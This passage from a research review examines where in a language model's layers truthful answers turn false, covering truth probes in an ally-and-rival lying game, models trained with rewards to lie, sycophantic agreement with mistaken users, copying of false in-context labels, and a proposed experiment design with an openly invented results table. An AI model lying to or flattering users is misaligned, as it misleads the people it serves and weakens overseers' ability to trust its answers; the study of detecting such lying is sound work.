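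For one wording, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the unchanged probe 0.986 on the same rival trials, although both had classified every held-out ally trial correctly. A researcher with only the honest data could not have told which probe to trust. Results from the refitted probes alone would have suggested that some wordings make the model reverse its representation of the truth.

However, keeping one probe fixed isn't always safer. A probe fitted on both roles in the original game, where the prompt states the bit, fell to 0.282 in a version where the model has to work out the bit. New probes reached 1.000 in that version.

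### Is the truth only copied from the prompt?

In the main game, the prompt states the bit, so the probe may be reading a retained copy of the input, which would explain why it works as early as layer 4. The result is also less relevant to a lie about Paris, because there the model has to supply the fact itself.

In the version where the model works out the bit, one prompt has 74 items in queue P and 21 in queue Q, and the bit is 1 if P holds fewer, so the answer is 0. In other prompts the bit is 1 if P holds *more*, so finding the answer takes both the numbers and the rule. The bit is again an XOR, which a linear probe can't calculate from the result of the comparison and the rule.

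In an instructed Gemma-2-9B model, the probe fitted on both roles was at chance up to layer 16 (38% of the model's depth). It scored 1.000 at layer 24 (57%) and at the final layer. At layers 8 and 16, both inputs to the comparison were perfectly readable but its result was not, which suggests that the model, not the probe, made the comparison. A probe fitted on some wordings of the problem also worked on new ones, with an AUROC of 0.98 at layer 28 and 0.93 at the final layer.

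This is better evidence that a truth the model has computed can last to the final layer. But this model gave rivals a false answer only 54.5% of the time and answered allies correctly only 73.3% of the time, so many of its replies were guesses or mistakes rather than lies. Three attempts to use rewards to train a model to lie reliably in this version of the game failed. Nobody has yet shown that a computed truth can be read perfectly from the final layer of a model that lies on every trial of this game. The quirky models provide some of the missing evidence because they also had to work out sums and recall facts, but their final-layer scores were lower.

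### Is it more than the next word?

At the final layer, a probe for the secret bit may be detecting only the token the model is about to produce. The random letters address this problem.

At the Mistral model's final layer, one probe read the secret bit with an AUROC of 1.000 and another read the prescribed letter with 0.975. The study presents this as evidence against the view that late layers are "just the output token". The model always gave rivals the same value, so the prescribed letter often differed from the one it was about to produce. The final vector therefore held two facts that didn't determine the output. This fixed answer also makes Mistral a poor example of a model holding the truth while deliberately stating a falsehood.

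In the simpler version of the game, the study also removed from the activations the answer direction, which is the difference between the two digits' unembedding rows, and then fitted new ally-only probes. The AUROC stayed at 0.000 in a rewarded Gemma model and went from 0.998 to 0.997 in an instructed Llama model. So an ally-only probe can read the truth backwards without using the direction that decides between the digits. The model must also represent its answer, or something closely related to it, in other directions. Because the test removed only one direction, other information about the output could still explain the reversal.

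### Does the model use the truth it still holds?

To find out whether these directions affect behaviour, the study added them to the residual stream of an instructed Gemma model on rival trials, in varying amounts. It compared the direction of the ally-only probe with that of the probe fitted on both roles:

| Layer | Relative depth | Cosine between the two directions | Effect on answers |
|---|---|---|---|
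| 8 | 19% | 0.996 | Similar for both |
| 16 | 38% | 0.986 | Similar for both |
| 24 | 57% | 0.773 | Ally-only direction stronger, until both control the answer at large doses |
| 32 | 76% | 0.603 | Ally-only direction much stronger |
| 40 | 95% | 0.540 | Almost none for either |

At layer 32, when the secret bit was 1, pushing along the ally-only direction varied the share of truthful answers from 16% to 93%. Pushing along the direction that was better for reading the truth varied it only from 37% to 52%. When the bit was 0, pushing along this second direction never produced a truthful answer. In the rewarded Gemma model, which lied on every trial, it changed at most 2 of 1,000 answers.

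These pushes were the same on every trial, whatever the bit was. They could make the model favour the answer 1 without affecting how it uses the truth, so even the strong effect doesn't identify what the ally-only direction represents. At layer 40 the model may already have turned the value into a letter, making it too late to affect the answer by changing the value, but the study doesn't test this.

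Removing the truth would test more directly whether the model uses it, but the study didn't manage to remove it. After the probe's direction was removed from the rewarded Gemma model, a newly fitted probe still recovered the bit perfectly, and removing up to eight directions didn't fully erase it. The model's behaviour hardly changed, but this doesn't show that the truth was unused, because it was still there.

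Tiwari and colleagues found a similar gap between what a truth probe reads and what the model uses to answer. Removing the 16 features that mattered only to the probe changed few of the model's answers, but it shifted the probe's output about five times as much as removing the 16 features that mattered to both.

### Where general truth probes fail

Both the quirky models and the game use narrow tasks. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* tests whether the same probe can detect truth across very different kinds of statement. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, probes transferred well between facts about the world, definitions, logic, fiction and ethics. They failed on two kinds of lie, with AUROCs of about 0.55.

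One was sycophantic lying, in which the model gave up its own answer to a science question because a user who claimed expertise preferred another. The other used the prompt "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world", followed by a true or a false statement. The study counts the true statements as lies because the user expects falsehoods. This reverses the labels for literal truth, so, as in the game, a probe's scores on the two sets of labels add up to 1. A probe that scores 0.55 on the study's labels scores 0.45 on literal truth, and detects neither lying nor literal truth.

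A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each one. The study concludes that a general truth direction exists and that narrower training data fail to find it. But because of the reversed labels, this probe learned to classify false statements as honest after the dishonest prompt, so in that case it tracks something closer to the prescribed answer than to the truth. By contrast, the probe fitted on both roles in the ally-and-rival game was trained to predict the secret bit, regardless of what the model was supposed to say. The two results are compatible if a model represents both the truth and the prescribed answer, and the labels determine which one a probe finds.

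Chat training seems to affect how much these representations overlap. Probes trained on the ordinary kinds of statement, excluding ethical ones, detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in two Llama base models. In the chat versions, the AUROC was 0.62 for the 70-billion-parameter model and 0.59 for the 8-billion-parameter model. The quirky models were mostly built on base models, so their results may not carry over fully to chat models.

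The main probes read layer 33 of 80 (41%), well before the late layers. But the study also tested transfer between ordinary statements and sycophantic lies at many depths, and in most models transfer peaked twice, in the middle layers and again in the late layers. The late peak would be hard to explain if late layers kept only what was specific to the next token.

The study also gives a reason not to rely too heavily on angles between probes. Ordinary cosine similarity explained only 56% of the variation in how well probes transferred between datasets. A version that gives more weight to directions along which the activations actually vary explained 98%:

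cos_Σ(w₁, w₂) = w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ · w₂ᵀΣw₂)

Here w₁ and w₂ are the weights of the two probes, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. The cosines in the ally-and-rival game are ordinary ones, so they show that the two probes differ but only roughly measure how much.

### What a surviving truth signal means for the explanations

Late layers can carry the truth and the prescribed answer at the same time, which rules out any version of the deceptive-output explanation in which those layers erase the truth. A weaker version, suggested by Long and colleagues, is still possible: the late layers read the truth and cause the model to give the opposite answer, but leave the original signal in place. The final-layer results support the claim that the facts remain, but not the claim that the change happens late, because in the Gemma and Llama models the ally-only probe had already reversed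 before the late layers began.

The truth seems to have no further use at the final layer, which is a difficulty for the next-token explanation. Once the model has settled on a false one-letter reply, the secret bit doesn't help to predict that letter, and the final layer's activations aren't available when the model processes later tokens. So the late layers don't contain only what helps with prediction. But the explanation is about what these layers do, and the signal can survive without their doing anything, because it stays in the residual stream unless a later layer cancels it. Training would encourage cancellation only if the leftover signal made predictions worse.

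The formatting explanation fits these results best. If the value to report is already set before the late layers, they only have to turn it into the right letter, and the truth can pass through them unused. But the answer can still change at that point. In the steering experiment, a large enough push at layer 32, about three quarters of the way through the model, turned many of its lies into true answers.

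## Can late layers make an answer false when nobody asked for a lie?

When a model follows an instruction to lie about a true-or-false question, its answer mostly reverses in the middle layers. The best evidence that later layers can turn a correct answer into a false one comes from prompts that contain wrong examples or a user's mistaken opinion, but no instruction to lie.

### Wrong examples in the prompt

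Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, gave models a list of labelled examples followed by a new item to label. In one task, the labels are "animal", "plant/vegetable" and "sport". A misleading prompt might label every vegetable "sport" and every sport "animal", then end with "beet" as the new item. The wrong labels follow a consistent rule, so the model can either name the true category or continue the pattern.

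They tested 11 models on 14 ordinary classification datasets. With 40 examples in the prompt, GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, was 28 percentage points less accurate after wrong labels than after correct ones. On tasks with more than two labels, it chose the label that continued the pattern of wrong labels about twice as often as it did without examples.

Halawi and colleagues then used the logit lens to read an answer from every layer. In early layers, accuracy was similar whether the prompt's labels were correct or wrong. After a "critical layer", accuracy rose with correct labels and fell with wrong ones. With wrong labels, stopping the model partway therefore often gave better answers than running every layer, which they call overthinking.

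| Model | Layers | Accuracies diverge at | Stopping here beats the full model | Datasets where it does (two are toy tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 28 | 13–14 (46–50%) | 16 (57%) | 15 of 16 |
| Llama-2-7B | 32 | 13–17 (41–53%) | 19 (59%) | 16 of 16 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B, instruction-tuned | 44 | 10–13 (23–30%) | 32 (73%) | 11 of 16 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | 9 (28%) | 5 (16%) | 11 of 16 |

In all four models, the harm begins well before the last third of the network. Halawi and colleagues use "late layers" to mean those after the critical layer, which include much of the middle of the network.

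To find out which components cause the harm, they set the outputs of later layers to zero, then repeated this with only the attention heads or only the MLPs. These are average accuracies after wrong labels, with standard errors of about 1.5 points:

| Model | Layers affected | Full model | Without these layers | Without their heads | Without their MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 17–28 | 37.4% | 47.7% | 47.6% | 38.0% |
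| GPT2-XL | 31–48 | 42.0% | 44.6% | 46.1% | 42.9% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 33–44 | 45.2% | 46.1% | 44.4% | 44.8% |

In GPT-J, removing the attention heads helped as much as removing whole layers, but removing the MLPs did almost nothing. The effect was smaller in GPT2-XL and absent in GPT-NeoX, where the experiment covered only the last quarter of the network. Even in GPT-J, the later layers account for less than half of the harm. The full model's accuracy is 28.1 points lower with wrong labels than with correct ones, and the gap is still 16.3 points without layers 17–28.

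### Heads that copy false labels

An *induction head* is an attention head that looks for an earlier passage resembling the current one and copies what came next. Halawi and colleagues suspected that some later heads do this with false labels. For "beet", such a head would attend to the labels after "tomato", "garlic" and "kale", all of them "sport", and raise the score of "sport". They rated each head by

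score = A_same − A_other / (n − 1)

where A_same is its total attention to the labels of examples from the same category as the new item, A_other is its attention to the remaining labels, and n is the number of categories. With three categories, a head that puts 60% of its attention on the labels after vegetables and 20% on the others scores 0.5. A head that gives each category 30% scores 0.

They chose GPT-J's five highest-scoring heads using only the toy task about animals, plants and sports. Setting these heads to zero reduced the gap between correct and wrong labels by an average of 39% on the 14 other datasets. Removing five random heads had little effect.

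Removing the copying heads lowered accuracy with correct labels by only 1.3 points. We would expect a small drop even if these heads copy correct labels as well as false ones, because the model can often reach the correct answer without them. The small drop therefore doesn't show that the heads only produce false answers.

### Why prediction training rewards copying

A good predictor should continue a consistent error. Suppose that a task has two labels and that most writers mislabel 5% of their examples. One writer in a thousand swaps the two labels, and then departs from the swapped scheme 5% of the time. After k wrong labels in a row, the odds that the writer has swapped them are

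odds = (0.001 / 0.999) × (0.95 / 0.05)^k

This gives the following predictions for the next label:

| Wrong labels so far | Probability that the writer swapped the labels | Probability that the next label is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 5% |
| 1 | 2% | 7% |
| 2 | 27% | 29% |
| 3 | 87% | 84% |
| 4 | 99% | 94% |

After three examples with swapped labels, the best prediction is another wrong label. These errors follow a rule, unlike the random falsehoods in the artificial data of Ravfogel and colleagues. The predictor needs the correct labels to recognise the swap, so its false answer depends on information about the truth, although it has no aim to mislead.

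Evidence also suggests that copying helps prediction in practice. In the small networks of *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), stronger induction heads were associated with lower prediction error. *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022) found that models that overfitted to repeated text were worse at predicting new text, and their induction heads and ability to copy deteriorated at the same time. Copying a pattern doesn't require a standard transformer. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that Mamba2, which has a different architecture, also learns consistently flipped labels from a prompt.

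Halawi and colleagues checked whether the model had simply learned new names for the categories, in which case it would never override a true answer. In a test with film reviews, they replaced the labels "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B". Accuracy again fell in the later layers after wrong labels. But intermediate layers did better than chance only with "Positive" and "Negative", so the ordinary meaning of the words competes with the pattern in the prompt.

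### Later tests with wrong examples

The tuned lens also shows overthinking, including in models that Halawi and colleagues hadn't tested. In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) studied a related problem in newer Qwen and Llama models. The models had to infer an unknown arithmetic operation from several examples, one of which used a different operation. That single example lowered accuracy by up to 58 points.

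Probes could read both operations from the early and middle layers, but the logit lens showed confident predictions only in late layers. Jiao and colleagues also found late heads that shifted towards supporting the wrong operation. Removing five of them improved Qwen3-0.6B's performance by a relative 10%. In Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, removing up to ten such heads improved performance by at most 2%. Late heads therefore contribute to these errors, but in the larger models no small group of them explains much. The models also had no prior knowledge of the right operation, so the late layers were not overriding a stored truth.

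Recent models still follow false patterns about familiar facts. In *When Context Misleads*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,500 prompts whose examples apply a pseudoscientific rule. The prompts also include hints that the rule is only someone's theory. Of the answers that followed either reality or the false rule, 55% of GPT-5.6 Sol's and 14% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's followed reality.

Li and colleagues looked for the cause in Qwen3-4B and found MLP neurons, mostly in the last three layers, that favour the false answer when the prompt contains the misleading examples. Resetting the top 50 neurons to the values they have without those examples moved the score difference only 0.07 points towards the true answer. This shows that late MLPs can contribute a little, but the researchers searched only the last third of the model, so they can't tell whether late layers contribute more than earlier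 ones.

### Agreeing with a mistaken user

Sycophancy can occur without any examples in the prompt. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) added a wrong opinion, such as "I believe the right answer is B", to multiple-choice questions. Seven models agreed with it 64% of the time on average. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the logit lens showed the model switching to the user's answer around layer 19 of 32, or 59% of the way through.

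Wang and colleagues describe this as deeper layers overriding learned knowledge. But the correct answer never gained a strong lead when the prompt included the opinion, so their results don't show late layers reversing a finished answer. They patched layer 32 to confirm the role of late layers, but that is the last layer, where a patch always transfers the answer.

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, added a control that separates the opinion from the answer. In one version of each question, the user endorses a wrong option. In another, there is no opinion, but the correct option has a different letter, so an honest model should also change its reply. They copied the residual stream at the answer position from the original question into each version:

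- With swapped letters, copying began to restore the original letter at layer 17 of 32 (53%).
- With the user's opinion, it began to do so around layer 12 (38%).

The opinion thus reaches the answer position before the model retrieves an answer. From layer 17 onwards, mostly the same heads mattered for the sycophantic answer and for the honest change of letter (r = 0.85). In earlier layers, the heads' effects on the two were only weakly correlated (r = 0.26). Removing a few of the early opinion heads eliminated most of Llama's sycophancy but barely affected its accuracy when no opinion was present. In the Mistral and Gemma models, the opinion signal was spread over more heads.

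This supports the next-token explanation, because the later heads retrieve whichever answer earlier layers have pointed them to. Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, found a similar mechanism when a prompt contained a persuasive but false passage. A few middle-layer heads copied whichever option they attended to, and the passage redirected their attention to the wrong one. MLPs had much less effect.

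The opinion heads aren't typical induction heads. Most of them also mattered when the user described the wrong answer without using any of its words. When the user only asked "Are you sure?", the heads involved were partly different, and some seemed to suppress the model's original answer. Copying a label is therefore only one of several ways a model can reach a false answer.

### What sycophancy and lying share

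*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* argues that a sycophantic model registers the user's error but agrees anyway. Across twelve models, a median of 67% of the heads most active in sycophancy were also among the most active when the model judged whether a statement was true. The directions for the two tasks were most similar at 50–80% of the models' depth. In Qwen2.5-72B, the shared heads are in layers 50–79 of 80, which puts many of them in the late layers.

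These heads seem to carry information about the error more than they cause the agreement, since removing them made Gemma-2-2B far more sycophantic. Their influence is also limited. In Mistral-7B and two 70-billion-parameter Llama models, copying the heads' outputs from runs with a correct opinion into runs with a wrong one closed only 13–19% of the difference in answer scores, compared with 1% or less for random heads.

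The overlap with instructed lying, which is smaller in most models, may have a simpler cause. The lying prompts tell the model which false answer to assert, and the sycophancy prompts also contain a wrong answer for the model to accept, so the same heads might respond to the wrong answer in both cases. Chen and colleagues add that the study found its heads by comparing correct with incorrect opinions, so the heads probably reflect truthfulness rather than the opinion itself.

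To find evidence of a late override, the study compares logit lens results on questions where the model resisted the user with those where it gave in. In Gemma-2-2B, the difference between the two groups peaked at 20.1 points at layer 19 of 26 and fell to 8.9 by the end. Mistral-7B showed a similar fall after layer 30 of 32, but Llama-3.1-70B showed none. The difference would also shrink if late layers lowered all scores together, as confidence-regulating neurons do, so the fall doesn't prove that a correct answer was overturned.

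Late MLPs may matter more in sycophancy than in the experiments with false labels. In Qwen2.5-72B, removing a single MLP between layers 62 and 78 changed the score difference between agreeing and disagreeing by up to 4.7 points. Removing any one of the eight MLPs tested before layer 50 changed it by at most 0.6. But there is no such test on ordinary questions, so we can't tell whether these late MLPs are connected to sycophancy in particular.

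### Is it deception?

A model can also give a false answer that its internal state contradicts when nothing in the prompt is misleading. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, compared the answers of GPT2-XL and GPT-J with linear probes on their final layers. They counted a probability above two thirds as confidently right, one below one third as confidently wrong, and anything between as uncertain. They then sorted the cases where the probe did better into three classes:

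| Class | Model's answer | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | Confidently wrong | Uncertain |
| Heterogeneity | Uncertain | Confidently right |
| "Deception" | Confidently wrong | Confidently right |

Heterogeneity is the idea that each method works better on different questions, so it also includes the opposite case, in which the model is confidently right and the probe is uncertain.

Most disagreements were confabulation or heterogeneity. Only CREAK (true and false claims) produced a significant share of "deception", and the probes also made many confident errors there. Confident contradictions were rare on BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) and SciQ (science questions).

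| Dataset | GPT2-XL: answers | GPT2-XL: probe | GPT-J: answers | GPT-J: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 61.8% | 62.9% | 61.8% | 62.5% |
| SciQ | 76.1% | 78.8% | 84.1% | 88.6% |
| CREAK | 51.1% | 63.5% | 50.4% | 71.0% |

On CREAK, both models' own answers were no better than guessing, which isn't evidence of systematic lying. The models may have tended to give the same answer regardless of the claim, and Liu and colleagues suspect that a better prompt would change the results.

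The probes' advantage came largely from better calibration, meaning their confidence matched their accuracy more closely. The probes had also learned from many labelled examples, while the models answered without any. When Liu and colleagues trained GPT2-XL on the same kind of questions, its answers beat the probe by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, though the probe stayed 1.7 points ahead on BoolQ. Averaging the probabilities from GPT-J and its probe raised accuracy on SciQ to 90.5%, so each had information the other lacked.

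These results don't contradict the experiments with wrong labels, even though both used GPT-J. Halawi and colleagues changed the prompt and showed that particular heads made the answers worse, which uncertainty alone can't explain. But a false answer with a known internal cause isn't necessarily deceptive. Liu and colleagues put "deception" in quotation marks because, in humans, it involves a model of what someone else believes, and they don't claim that GPT2-XL or GPT-J has one. The copying heads in GPT-J need only the earlier labels and some way to match similar items. They partly fit the deceptive-output explanation of where a true answer can become false, but not the idea that making it false is a special job.

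## Which experiments would tell the explanations apart?

Telling a model to lie about a true-or-false statement also tells it to reverse its answer. A component that matters for the lie may respond to the deceit, to the reversal, or only to unusual wording in the prompt. Lying prompts usually mix these. For example, Long and colleagues told the model that it is "dishonest", that it must "always be deceptive" and that it should assess the statement "incorrectly".

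An experiment that separates lying from reversal needs a harmless request for the opposite answer as a control. Campbell and colleagues could have used the prompt in which they only swapped "True" and "False" as this control, but they classed it as a lying prompt.

### Reversals without lies, and lies without reversals

The closest experiment to a proper control tests left and right. Yang and colleagues told models that Alice and Bob sit facing each other with a plant on Alice's left, then asked which side the plant is on for Alice or for Bob. Bob's answer is the opposite of Alice's, but neither is deceptive. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the left-right direction turned almost as far between the Alice and Bob questions (1.40 on a scale from 0 to 2) as the truth direction did between honesty and lying (1.45).

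This counts against the idea that the turn is unique to lying, although some turn is unavoidable whenever a model gives opposite answers in two conditions.

Yang and colleagues also tested lies without telling the model to reverse anything. In one prompt, the model plays a Volkswagen salesman who must make the company sound appealing, and a customer asks whether a rigged emissions test was an accident. The truth directions also turned with this prompt. However, the prompt changes the model's role and incentives as well as its honesty, so it needs separate controls.

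### Five conditions on the same facts

A decisive experiment would put the same statements to a model under five kinds of instruction:

| Condition | Example instruction | Opposite answer? | States a falsehood? | Deceives? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Answer truthfully | No | No | No |
| Lie | Mislead the user about this statement | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Harmless reversal | Use our code, in which "false" means true and "true" means false | Yes | No | No |
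| Role-play | Answer as Charles Darwin would have | Sometimes | Sometimes, in character | No |
| Change of format | Answer truthfully, in lower case | No | No | No |

The role-play condition needs characters who are wrong about only some things, because playing a character who is wrong about everything would just be another way of reversing the truth. Sturgeon and colleagues wrote suitable statements for 15 historical characters. For each character, they wrote truths he would have accepted, truths he would have rejected, falsehoods he would have believed and falsehoods he would have rejected, with 120 statements in each group. A model playing Darwin should say that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves but reject other falsehoods on the same topic, so it can't find the answers by reversing the truth. The other four conditions could use the same statements.

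Each condition also needs many differently worded prompts. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 deception probes on Gemma-2-9B, varying the pair of honest and dishonest instructions, the training statements, the tokens and the layer. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in the probes' performance, while the choice between layers 20, 25 and 31 explained only 2.7%. Researchers who use one lying prompt and one harmless prompt could easily mistake an effect of wording for an effect of deceit.

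The answer symbols should vary too. Each prompt could use two randomly chosen letters and state which one means true, as in the ally-and-rival game of *The Truth Was Never Gone*. Researchers would record four labels for every run: the truth, the prescribed answer, the prescribed letter and the letter the model gave. If honest and reversed answers, true and false statements, and the two ways of assigning the letters are equally common, any two of the first three labels agree exactly half the time. A probe that reads only the letter would then predict the truth no better than chance.

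The fourth label is necessary because models don't always obey. Long and colleagues gave seven chat models an honest and a deceptive instruction about simple affirmative statements:

| Model | Correct when told to be truthful | Correct when told to deceive |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 10% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 99% | 60% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 95% | 49% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98% | 16% |
| Mistral-7B | 96% | 92% |
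| Qwen2.5-7B | 97% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 94% | 60% |

They describe all these models as readily following deceptive instructions, but only two of them consistently lied when given this prompt. The larger Llama lied far less often than the smaller one, so a bigger model won't necessarily produce more lies to study.

### What control tasks can rule out

Even with balanced labels, a probe can score well for the wrong reason. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check whether a probe is reading a property from the model or learning the task by itself. For a probe that identifies parts of speech, the control task gives every distinct word a random tag and keeps that tag wherever the word appears. The probe can learn these tags only by memorising words. Its selectivity is

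selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe that scores 97% on the real task and 95% on the control may be relying mostly on memorisation. Hewitt and Liang found that simple linear probes were more selective than small neural networks at similar accuracy on part-of-speech tagging, which is a reason to prefer linear probes for truth as well.

Later work found problems with the method. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task gives "love" a single tag, although the word can be a noun or a verb, so the task doesn't resemble real language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.5% on a control task, only 19.8 points below its score on the real one. By this measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. A vector that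 identifies a word already contains what a probe needs to look up the word's random tag, so a high control score isn't always due to the probe.

In an experiment on lying, the main risk of memorisation comes from using the same facts in every condition. A probe could learn from the honest runs that "Paris is in France" belongs with the true statements, then recognise the sentence in the lying runs. To test for this, researchers could give each fact a random label, train a probe on the honest runs and test it on the same facts in the lying runs. If the probe predicts the random labels better than chance, they should keep separate facts for testing.

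A different control is needed for probes that predict whether the model will lie, because such a probe may only detect the instruction. *The Truth Was Never Gone* gives the share of runs in which the two labels agree, assuming that both instructions are equally common:

agreement = ½ [(1 − lies under the honest instruction) + lies under the lying instruction]

If a model lies in 2% of the runs where it is told to be honest and 90% of the runs where it is told to lie, a probe that detects only the instruction correctly identifies whether the model lied 94% of the time, given equal numbers of each kind of run.

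*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) deals with a similar problem. Its probes predict whether an activation from a model's written reasoning will produce the right answer when patched into another run. Activations from earlier positions succeed more often, so a probe might detect only the position. To test this, the paper trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations from the same position. The real probes beat the controls by an average of 0.284 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B. In experiments on lying, researchers could shuffle the labels within each instruction and require the real probe to beat a control trained on the shuffled labels.

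### Models represent combinations they may never use

A selective probe still doesn't show that the model uses what the probe reads. The LessWrong post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* gives the clearest example. It describes a test on statements about cities, each with "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front and half containing the word "not". A linear probe on LLaMA-2-13B could tell almost perfectly whether a statement either began with "Alice:" or contained "not", but not both. It is hard to see what use the model would have for this combination.

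This matters because the prescribed answer is also an XOR of truth and instruction, so a probe might decode it from a layer that comes before the model starts to reverse anything.

A linear probe can get 75% accuracy on an XOR by reading the two features separately, so only higher scores are evidence that the model represents the combination. Shuffling the model's weights stopped the probe from beating 75%. The combination therefore seems to depend on something the model learned rather than on its architecture alone.

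The discussion under the post raised several doubts:

- One commenter tried a similar test on product reviews with another model. Probes got over 90% on the separate features but at most 75% on the XOR.
- In the tiny Pythia-70m, another test exceeded 75% only at the last layer and at one stage of training.
- Some probes on the shuffled network scored well below 50%, which should be rare if the training and test data are independent. The author traced this to splitting a small, balanced dataset, and the low scores disappeared with 10,000 new examples.
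- Combining a feature with "not" may be useful for predicting text after all, since negation changes what a sentence implies.

Another commenter suggested that models may not calculate such XORs separately. They may just represent one feature slightly differently when the other is present. A little algebra shows why that would be enough. Code the truth (T) and the instruction (R) as +1 or −1, with R = −1 for lying, so that the prescribed answer is A = T × R. Suppose that the model writes the truth along a direction u, but the instruction tilts it slightly along a perpendicular direction w:

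T(u + εR·w) = T·u + εA·w

The prescribed answer now appears along w with strength ε, although the model has only represented the truth a little unevenly. If ε is 0.05 and the random spread along w is 0.02, a probe along w has an AUROC above 0.999.

This explanation weakens the evidence from a probe that detects the prescribed answer early, but not the evidence from comparing the honest and lying truth directions. If the truth signal had strength 1 and the answer signal 0.05, the cosine between the two directions would be 0.995, and accidental interference is unlikely to be strong enough to make it negative.

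### Changing only the late layers

Interventions can show whether the late layers do the reversing. For each statement, researchers would run the honest and lying prompts with the same letter code, then copy only the late layers' contributions from the honest run into the lying one. Let m be the score of the letter for the true answer minus the score of the other letter. The share of the difference that the patch restores is

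restored = (m_patched − m_lying) / (m_honest − m_lying)

Researchers should also count how many answers the patch changes, because the fraction of the difference that it restores can be well above zero even if the late layers only strengthen an answer that earlier layers have chosen. For example, if m is +3 in the honest run and the patch moves it from −3 to −1 in the lying run, the patch restores a third of the difference, but the answer stays false.

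Researchers should then repeat the patch in harmless reversals and role-play. They should also select important heads on lies and test them on reversals, and vice versa. To keep the test fair, they shouldn't choose new heads for the second task. Merrill and Srivastava followed this rule when they moved from their card game to other situations.

They also compared patching in activations from honest answers with patching in activations from deceptive sentences in unrelated reasoning. If both suppress a lie, the patch has probably just disrupted the model. Replacing random heads from the same layers is another check, since some layers may be sensitive to any change.

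Randomised letters can also show where the model turns a verdict into a letter. This test uses a lying run and an honest run about a true statement, with the letter codes chosen so that both runs answer K, which means "false" in the lying run and "true" in the honest one. The experimenter then copies the residual stream at the answer position from the honest run into the lying one. If the copied activations carry the letter, the model still answers K. If they carry the verdict "true" and later layers translate it using the lying run's code, the model switches to the other letter.

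Finally, the experiment has to measure damage to ordinary text. Removing a late component may stop lies simply because the model can no longer predict well. A suitable measure is the increase in loss on text that has nothing to do with lying:

increase = average of [ln p_before(next token) − ln p_after(next token)]

An increase of 0.1 nats in next-token loss means that the probability of the actual next token typically falls by about 10%. Researchers could remove another set of late components whose removal increases the loss by the same amount. If lies become equally rare, there is no reason to think that the first set was specific to lying.

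Tiwari and colleagues did part of this at a middle layer of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. After they removed features that affected the model's answers, its distribution over next tokens shifted by an average KL divergence of 0.11 nats, and every reply was still a valid "True" or "False". But they measured this on prompts from the lying task, so the result is only weak evidence of how much the removal would damage the model's predictions on other text.

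### Results that would separate the explanations

The numbers below are invented. "Patching" means copying the late layers' contributions from honest runs, and "removing" means switching off the late components that mattered most for lies.

| Measurement | Deceptive-output | Next-token | Formatting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final-layer probe for truth (AUROC) | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Final-layer probe for the prescribed answer (AUROC) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
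| Lies that patching makes true | 85% | 40% | 3% |
| Harmless reversals that patching undoes | 10% | 40% | 3% |
| False role-play answers that patching makes true | 10–85% | 40% | 3% |
| Requested formats that removing spoils | 1% | 20% | 30% |
| Increase in loss on ordinary text from removing | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The probe scores are the same in every column because all three explanations allow the final layer to hold both the truth and the prescribed answer. Probes at earlier layers can suggest when the answer forms, but they can't show which components a lie depends on or whether other tasks use them.

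The most important comparison is between lies and harmless reversals. The deceptive-output explanation predicts a large gap between the effects of patching on the two. The next-token explanation predicts equal effects, but they need not be 40%. If both were 85%, late layers would reverse answers without having any special role in lying. Role-play would help to interpret any gap. If patching affected role-play as much as lies, the late layers would specialise in false statements, whether or not anyone was deceived.

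Showing that two effects are equal takes more data than showing a large gap. If patching changes about 40% of answers in both conditions, 100 statements per condition leave an uncertainty of about 14 percentage points either way on the difference. With 1,000, it falls to about 4. (These are 95% intervals for independent samples. Using the same statements in both conditions should usually narrow them.)

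One-word lies mostly reverse before the late layers, so the same comparison should also cover the middle layers. Finding a specialised lying mechanism there would support the deceptive-output explanation's claim that such a mechanism exists, but contradict its claim that the mechanism is in the late layers.

### What researchers have already done

Several experiments include parts of this design, but none of them combines the parts:

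| Part | Closest experiment | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless reversal | Yang and colleagues: left and right | The same facts as in the lies, and patching in both tasks |
| Role-play | Sturgeon and colleagues: historical characters | Lies and reversals, and readings at the answer position |
| Separate labels for truth, answer and letter | *The Truth Was Never Gone*: ally and rival | Harmless reversals, and reliable lies about facts the prompt doesn't state |
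| Interventions at different depths | Campbell and colleagues and Huan and colleagues: groups of five layers | A comparison of lies with harmless reversals |
| Damage to other predictions | Tiwari and colleagues: change in next-token probabilities | Late layers and ordinary text |

Halawi and colleagues did switch off late layers alone, but their prompts contained false labels and no instruction to lie.

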